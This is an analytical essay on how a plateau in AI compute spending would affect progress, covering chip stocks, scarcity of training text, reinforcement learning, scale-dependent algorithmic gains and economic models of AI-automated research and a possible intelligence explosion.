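These rates apply to the compute that developers can buy each year. Chips from earlier years keep running, so growth in the total stock of compute slows less abruptly. Suppose that spending doubles every year until the plateau and then stays flat, that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year throughout, and that chips last five years. Before the plateau, developers buy 2.8 times as much compute each year as the year before, and their stock grows at the same rate. In the table, 1 is the amount of compute bought in the last year of spending growth.

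| Years after the last spending increase | Compute bought | Installed stock | Growth of stock | Growth of stock at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.8-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.93 | 1.9-fold | 1.89-fold |
| 2 | 1.96 | 4.84 | 1.65-fold | 1.69-fold |
| 3 | 2.74 | 7.46 | 1.54-fold | 1.60-fold |
| 4 | 3.84 | 10.95 | 1.47-fold | 1.54-fold |
| 5 | 5.38 | 15.32 | 1.40-fold | 1.49-fold |

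The stock of chips nearly doubles in the first year of flat spending because so few wear out. Developers add 1.4 units that year and retire less than 0.02, because the chips wearing out are five years old and date from a time when developers bought little. In the fifth year they add 5.4 units and retire one, and from then on the stock grows only as fast as purchases.

Over the five years, the stock grows 9.9-fold. It would have grown 5.4-fold if growth had dropped to 1.4-fold immediately, so the delay has a modest benefit, equal to a little under two years of growth at the slower rate. The stock would have grown 172-fold if spending had kept doubling, and more than half of the slowdown, measured in doublings, still happens in the first year.

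Old chips are less useful for training a developer's largest model, unless the developer can spread the run over several sites. But they can run experiments and serve customers, which frees the newest system for training.

The last column uses rates closer to the current ones. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), an Epoch AI estimate from October, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, growth in spending accounts for the other 1.7-fold. This roughly matches Epoch AI's price data, which show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from $39 billion at the end of 2024 to $60 billion a year later. A plateau in spending would therefore reduce annual growth in the computing power sold from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold.

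Sales grew sixfold in 2023, so some slowing has already happened. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. A few quarters of weak sales are therefore little evidence of a plateau.

FLOP may also be the wrong unit for some purposes. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. An agent produces its output one small piece at a time, and the chips must fetch the model from memory for each piece, so they often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore combines FLOP per second with measures of memory and of communication between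 chips.

On a flat budget, the number of agents at work could keep growing faster than compute. Li's two figures differ by a factor of 1.8 for the year. Assuming the same factor for every year of a plateau would be optimistic, because much of one year's gain can come from a single new generation of chips.

After total spending levels off, the leading AI developers could keep increasing their compute for a while by outbidding everyone else for chips, since other companies use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

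### The supply of text

More compute helps only if the developer has enough to train on. AI developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the size of a model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Researchers find the best ratio by experiment. The 2022 Chinchilla study found about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later found about 40 for its larger Llama 3.

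Most of the newest models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models give better results for the same training compute, but they need more text. Nesov cites a January 2025 paper that measured the difference. A model that uses one parameter in eight needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. A model that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many. Starting from Meta's 40, that makes 120 and 240. If *r* is the ratio, the text required is

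tokens = √(*r* × training compute ÷ 6)

| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 160 trillion tokens | 580 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Developers have far less good text than this. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text.

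AI developers can train on the same text more than once. A 2023 paper that Nesov cites found that up to about five passes over a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help somewhat, up to about 15. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest 2026 model needs. The 2028 model would need about 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thought would probably not work well.

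One reader suspected that the limit is even tighter, because the 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens and a much larger collection already repeats the same facts in many different wordings. Nesov replied that the paper found some benefit from as many as 60 passes. In one of its tests, two passes over the better half of a dataset also beat one pass over the whole. A developer could therefore repeat its best text many times and leave out the worst. Nobody in the exchange had results for collections of tens of trillions of tokens, where the answer matters most.

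A spending plateau slows the growth in demand for text. The amount of text needed for training rises with the square root of compute, so it grows 88% a year when compute grows 3.55-fold a year and 18% when compute grows 1.4-fold. But text would already be scarce when the plateau began. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would require 45 times as much text, or about 63,000 trillion tokens. Nesov concluded that this second 2,000-fold increase would improve pretraining less than the first.

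This conclusion assumes developers keep using current methods. They could make models less sparse, train on video, or use AI systems to write new text, though careless use of AI-written text makes models worse. People learn from far less text than any model does, so much more efficient methods must be possible. The data shortage had not visibly slowed pretraining by late 2026, when pretraining loss was improving several times faster than before, according to OpenAI's figures.

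### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text than pretraining. The usual method is to give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this creates new abilities or only draws out abilities the model already had after pretraining. If it only draws them out, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a shortage of compute and text for pretraining eventually limits overall progress.

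The main evidence came from a test called pass@k, in which a model gets *k* attempts at each problem and passes if at least one is correct. A model that passes only after hundreds of attempts can in some sense solve the problem, but not reliably.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. With one attempt per problem, training raises its score from 2% to 40%. With 100 attempts, the base model scores 87% and the trained model only 50%. The two models score the same at about 34 attempts. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

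*Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, reports this pattern. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Different versions of the training method barely moved the crossing point, and longer training sometimes lowered it. Nesov, who discusses the paper at length, inferred that the base model's score at the crossing point might be an upper limit for the trained model, however long the training. Another paper, known as s1, gives similar evidence. Training on just 1,000 worked examples brought ordinary models close to the level of models trained with reinforcement learning, and that seems too few examples to teach an ability from nothing.

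The Tsinghua experiments covered only 150 to 450 training steps, so they are weak evidence about much heavier training. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess and Go entirely through reinforcement learning, so the method can in principle create abilities. One reader offered DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes formal proofs, as a counterexample, because its score still rose from 86.6% with 1,024 attempts to 88.9% with 8,192. Nesov answered that the comparison lacks the base model's score and that DeepSeek had also used other kinds of training.

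Nesov expected the uncertainty to be mostly gone by 2028. Results from 2026 are already evidence against a low ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Its dashboard shows the best score rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If reinforcement learning had offered only a one-time gain, the rise should have slowed within two years. Instead, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the trend.

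AI systems are also contributing to new mathematics, where nobody could have given them the answers beforehand. According to Epoch AI, 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

A weaker form of the 2025 argument could still be right. Base models improved over the same period, so reinforcement learning may have drawn out more ability because the base models had more of it. Neither the index nor the count of preprints can separate the two effects. Separating them would require comparing a heavily trained model with its own base model, using thousands of attempts at each problem.

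Even if reinforcement learning never adds an ability directly, it may still help developers get past the limits of the first base model. Another reader of Nesov's post proposed using the trained model to write a large amount of checked work, then pretraining a new base model on it. The new model would do reliably what the old one did once in a hundred attempts, and would occasionally solve harder problems. A developer could repeat the cycle wherever a computer can check the answers. In most sciences, checking an answer requires a physical experiment, and cheaper chips do not reduce the time or money that takes.

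## How much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute

On a flat budget, the compute that developers can buy grows by only about 40% a year, so most further progress would have to come from better algorithms. Developers made their past algorithmic improvements while compute was growing much faster. If some of those improvements helped only because compute kept growing, a forecaster who extends the old trend to a period of flat spending will overestimate progress.

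The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which compares two models that reach the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute the old method needs ÷ training compute the new method needs

If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. A scale-independent algorithm has the same gain at every scale, so the gain would still be 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain of a scale-dependent algorithm grows with compute. It might be 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁵, so only developers who can afford large runs would get the full benefit.

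### Estimates from published results

For several years the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They used more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months, a gain of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Even so, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to growing compute and only 5–40% to algorithms. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published a faster estimate, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, based on benchmark scores rather than on how well models predict text. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions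 behind such estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

Estimates of this kind treat algorithmic progress as whatever compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after counting the inputs. The calculation assumes that capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by compute. At the opposite extreme, capability might equal the smaller of the two. A sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until developers had enough training compute to use it.

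It is hard to distinguish these possibilities using published results, because the developers with the newest algorithms usually also had the most compute. Researchers can distinguish them more easily by training old and new designs with the same compute.

### What the experiments found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They first ran ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version to see how much that component contributes. They tested a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a very small model with the design behind nearly all current language models.

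Most of the components contributed little. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) 1.17, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning less than 1.05. The two largest gains, each a little under 2, came from a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a change in how the model rescales its internal signals.

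The components also contributed less together than their separate gains implied. When the researchers reverted four of them at once, the old design needed 1.3 times as much compute, rather than the expected 3.4 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not fit it. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 in total, and they estimated from other papers that the untested ones added less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

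They found most of it by comparing designs at different scales. Before the Transformer, the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 30 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid:

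Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer.

| Training compute of the Transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
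| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10,000 |

The last row is the scale that Gundlach and colleagues assume for leading models in 2025. They also include a factor of two for mixture-of-experts, the usual way of making a model sparse, which brings the total gain over the LSTM to 21,400-fold.

Part of the total comes from what Gundlach and colleagues call Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The old advice did little harm in small runs, where both rules lead to similar models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 9× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

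| Source of the gain by 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, with the 2020 advice on size | 846 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | nearly 10 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.5 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gain, measured in doublings. The total gain up to 2023 was 6,930-fold, about a third of the older estimate. Better training data and many small improvements might explain the rest of that estimate.

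These totals are very rough. The largest models in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2025 extends the curves to about a million times more compute. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from a 2023 total of 3,360-fold, half the main figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Hardly anyone has tuned LSTMs for large-scale training, and better settings might narrow the gap. But in every variation, the Transformer and the rebalancing account for most of the measured progress.

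The paper probably underestimates how much depends on scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. A reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, objected that a comparison will miss much of the difference if it ignores how much more text a sparse model needs. Two later studies found that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated a factor of 7 in runs of 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP.

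### Progress at a fixed scale

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses these results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to compare algorithmic progress with and without growth in compute. With the growth that actually happened, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. If every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have raised it only 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months.

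Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which alone produced a nearly 90-fold gain at about that scale. All the other inventions of those eight years together contributed roughly another factor of two. Progress at a fixed scale therefore depended almost entirely on one invention, so those eight years are a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate.

The 2017 baseline can also make growth in compute look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary dense Transformers. Because the design never changes, the 63% comes entirely from growing compute. A forecaster who counts it as algorithmic progress will wrongly expect it to continue when compute stops growing.

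### Sorting methods by their need for compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if compute froze. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute. They class the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier words, as compute-dependent. Using published results, they estimated gains of 20–50 for the Transformer, 7–11 for mixture-of-experts and 5–7 for sparse attention. The compute-independent methods they examined had gains of 1.7 or less.

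They also tested five methods, and a combination of three of them, on two small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the standard design took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified design took to reach the same loss.

| Method | Class | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
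|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

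Both compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But neither had a gain above 1, so the experiment did not reach a scale at which they helped. The gains measured for the larger model may be too low, since both methods ended with a lower loss than the standard design, which should give a gain of at least 1.

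The results for the compute-independent methods support the paper's argument less well. Their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. The fall may be an accident of the setup, which used only two model sizes and runs far shorter than full training. If the gain kept falling at larger scales, these methods would be worth very little to a leading developer. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this possibility, since they found only a 1.3-fold gain from a similar set of changes.

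Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed similarly or worse. The elevenfold difference is a crude measure of efficiency, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities if compute stopped growing.

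One of DeepSeek's main methods was mixture-of-experts, which they themselves class as compute-dependent, with its largest benefits in runs above 10²³ FLOP. The case is therefore weak evidence about a country or company with only a few chips. It is better evidence about a spending plateau, because leading developers on a flat budget would still have enough compute to benefit from methods that work only at large scale.

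### Why scale dependence could also raise the forecast

The comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP suggests that algorithmic progress would roughly halve if compute stopped growing. Forethought points out that scale dependence also gives us less reason to trust that estimate. If different methods become useful at different scales, the number of methods researchers found for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how many remain to be found for runs of 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP.

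On this view, growth in compute makes new methods available, and researchers then take some time to find them. Large runs also make good methods easier to recognize. A new idea usually has to beat an older design that engineers have tuned for years, and at small scale that tuning can hide a real improvement. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. Even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM about 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, so researchers could not miss the improvement.

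When compute first plateaued, developers would be working at a scale that few people had explored. Algorithmic progress might stay near its earlier pace for the first few years, while researchers learned to use the compute they had, and slow later as fewer new methods suited to that scale were left to find. The evidence does not establish how long this would take.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another reason to expect a smaller slowdown. AI companies probably compare each model with their algorithms from a few months or a year earlier, so their figures for algorithmic progress reflect only a little growth in compute. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the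 company reports a 3.3-fold algorithmic gain.

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the 2025 algorithms takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Measured in doublings, that is about a quarter less progress than the uncorrected estimate. Davidson wants companies to publish this calculation with real numbers.

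A forecast depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress requires growing compute. In the running example, a developer's compute grows 2.8-fold a year before the plateau and 1.4-fold a year afterward, so it doubles about a third as often. Algorithms improve threefold a year before the plateau. The table assumes that the part of this progress that depends on growing compute also slows to a third of its earlier rate, while the rest continues unchanged.

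| Share that depends on compute growth | Basis | Algorithmic progress on a flat budget | Growth of effective compute | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the simple calculation | 3.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.1 |
| A quarter | Davidson's invented numbers | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Half | 155-fold against 21,400-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Nine tenths | the same, without the switch to the Transformer | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.1 |

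Before the plateau, effective compute doubles 3.1 times a year. Half is a sensible middle assumption, and it halves that pace. The lowest row assumes that nobody finds another method as good as the Transformer during the plateau. That would be pessimistic for a long plateau but ordinary for any particular three or four years.

### Text prediction and useful work

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining loss, which matters to users only indirectly. Gundlach and colleagues did not study the later stages of training, but they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That gain, made within about a year, is larger than all the scale-independent gains in their experiments.

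Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent too. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But no one has measured the gain from this training at a range of scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Measuring it would be hard because reinforcement learning comes last, so every earlier choice of data and training affects the result. Researchers also have no agreed test of how well the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and this carryover may be its main benefit.

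The effect of data quality is another gap, because better data may not help equally at every scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs, but that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If so, some gains that look independent of scale in small experiments disappear in large ones.

### Anthropic's small training runs

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. That is at most five times the compute used to train GPT-4 (2023) and, by Nesov's estimate, at most a fortieth of what the largest training systems of 2026 could supply. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added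 that more efficient methods let models reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

This seems to contradict a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, which found that scale alone explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier (MIT FutureTech, *3 Questions*, 2026). The two findings cover different periods and may rest on different data. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. If the study relied on such estimates for closed models, it attributed to compute some of the performance that came from better algorithms.

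Kaplan's figures are good evidence that a leading developer can make rapid progress without making its training runs much larger. The total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply move the compute to a later stage of training. The figures are evidence against the bottom row of the table above, at least for the size of the final run. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that they also undermine international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large groups of chips. Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all of them, and is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its strongest ones.

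A bigger problem with applying these figures to a plateau is that final training runs use only a small part of the compute Anthropic buys. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments in which researchers found the better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

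METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. Researchers and AI systems supply ideas and code, but testing them takes compute, so neither the ideas and code nor the compute is much use without the other.

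A company could therefore have kept its final training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and still have depended on growing compute for every improvement in its algorithms. Davidson's correction does not address this, because it holds constant the compute used in the final run but not the compute used in the experiments that led to the new methods. A plateau would slow the growth of both. The closest thing to a direct test would be for a leading developer to keep its experiment compute flat for a year or two while measuring how much its algorithms improved, but none has yet been in that position during the AI boom.

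## Whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute

Better algorithms come from research labour and experiment compute. A spending plateau slows the growth of experiment compute, but research labour can keep growing fast because AI systems now do some of the work and a developer can run many copies of them. If labour can replace experiments, algorithms may keep improving quickly while compute barely grows.

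In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms, become better researchers as a result, and accelerate progress without more chips. Opinions differ widely on how close this is. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step toward full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Even a mild version would matter after compute spending plateaus, because AI labour would only have to offset the lost compute growth.

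### The formula for labour and compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human and AI together), and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), in which more labour always raises Y, but by less with each addition. Below zero the inputs are complements, and more labour raises Y only up to a ceiling. Some papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements.

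Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Set α to 0.5 and measure everything relative to today, so that K, L and Y all start at 1. Let ρ be −0.2, and let labour grow without limit while compute stays fixed. A huge number raised to a negative power is nearly zero, so the labour term vanishes:

Y = 0.5^(1 ÷ −0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

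An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up algorithmic progress at most about 30-fold. The same calculation gives the pace of progress for other values of ρ and for smaller amounts of labour.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
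| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of ρ makes little difference with ten times the labour, unless ρ is close to −1, but it matters a great deal with a thousand times the labour. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so on a flat budget it rises by about 40% a year as chips improve. Most of this debate assumes constant compute, which would limit progress more than a spending plateau.

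### The argument for a bottleneck

Researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a change to a model will work. AI researchers could plan the experiments better and waste less compute, but once they had removed all the waste, compute would limit how fast they could make progress. Good ideas also get harder to find. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, progress at constant compute will slow down however many researchers there are.

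Epoch AI's estimate, covered in Davidson's note, uses a study of US manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital. That corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

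Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Most estimates also cover only a year or so. Over longer periods ρ comes out closer to zero, probably because companies reorganize production around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize in days or weeks.

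A stronger reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments run on it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is good evidence against a hard bottleneck, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and this growth may have hidden a weaker bottleneck.

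Davidson's own estimate rests mainly on a less convincing argument. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and so places ρ between −0.2 and 0. But once α is fixed, ρ and the ceiling determine each other, so anyone who starts from a high ceiling will get a ρ near zero.

Davidson also argues that the difference between −0.2 and 0 is small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table already shows a threefold difference at 1,000-fold. The note ends with an estimated 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

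The formula itself may be unsuitable. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* criticizes it as static because it relates one period's inputs to the same period's output. Whether progress runs away depends on how one year's output changes the next year's inputs.

Two further obstacles do not depend on ρ. The first is that training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* predicts that better algorithms will shorten these runs, as they have in the past. The second is that AI labour also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats inference compute, the compute used to run finished models, as a possible bottleneck separate from experiments. On a flat budget, chips that run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments or customers.

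### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies should have shifted heavily toward compute if the two are good substitutes, and kept buying them in similar proportions if they are complements. The estimate of σ is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute.

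The slope, σ, was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. But when Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models kept growing, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages even as the price of a unit of compute fell.

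Neither result is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that regression would fit well almost regardless of what the companies did. Adding training compute to the first regression changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the estimate were right.

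The paper is more useful for showing what an explosion would require. Let A be the quality of the algorithms. It improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where F is research effort from the CES formula, λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and φ is below 1 if improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that compute is fixed and that AI can do everything a human researcher does, so that better algorithms add labour by letting more copies run.

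| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − α)λ above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ above 1 |

If φ were above 1, progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. That has not happened, so Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible if the inputs are complements.

If researchers and compute are substitutes, the outcome depends on λ ÷ (1 − φ), usually written *r*, which is roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An intelligence explosion requires *r* above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. According to the same review, the evidence on compute bottlenecks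 is mixed, and automation had not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but newer systems were probably getting close.

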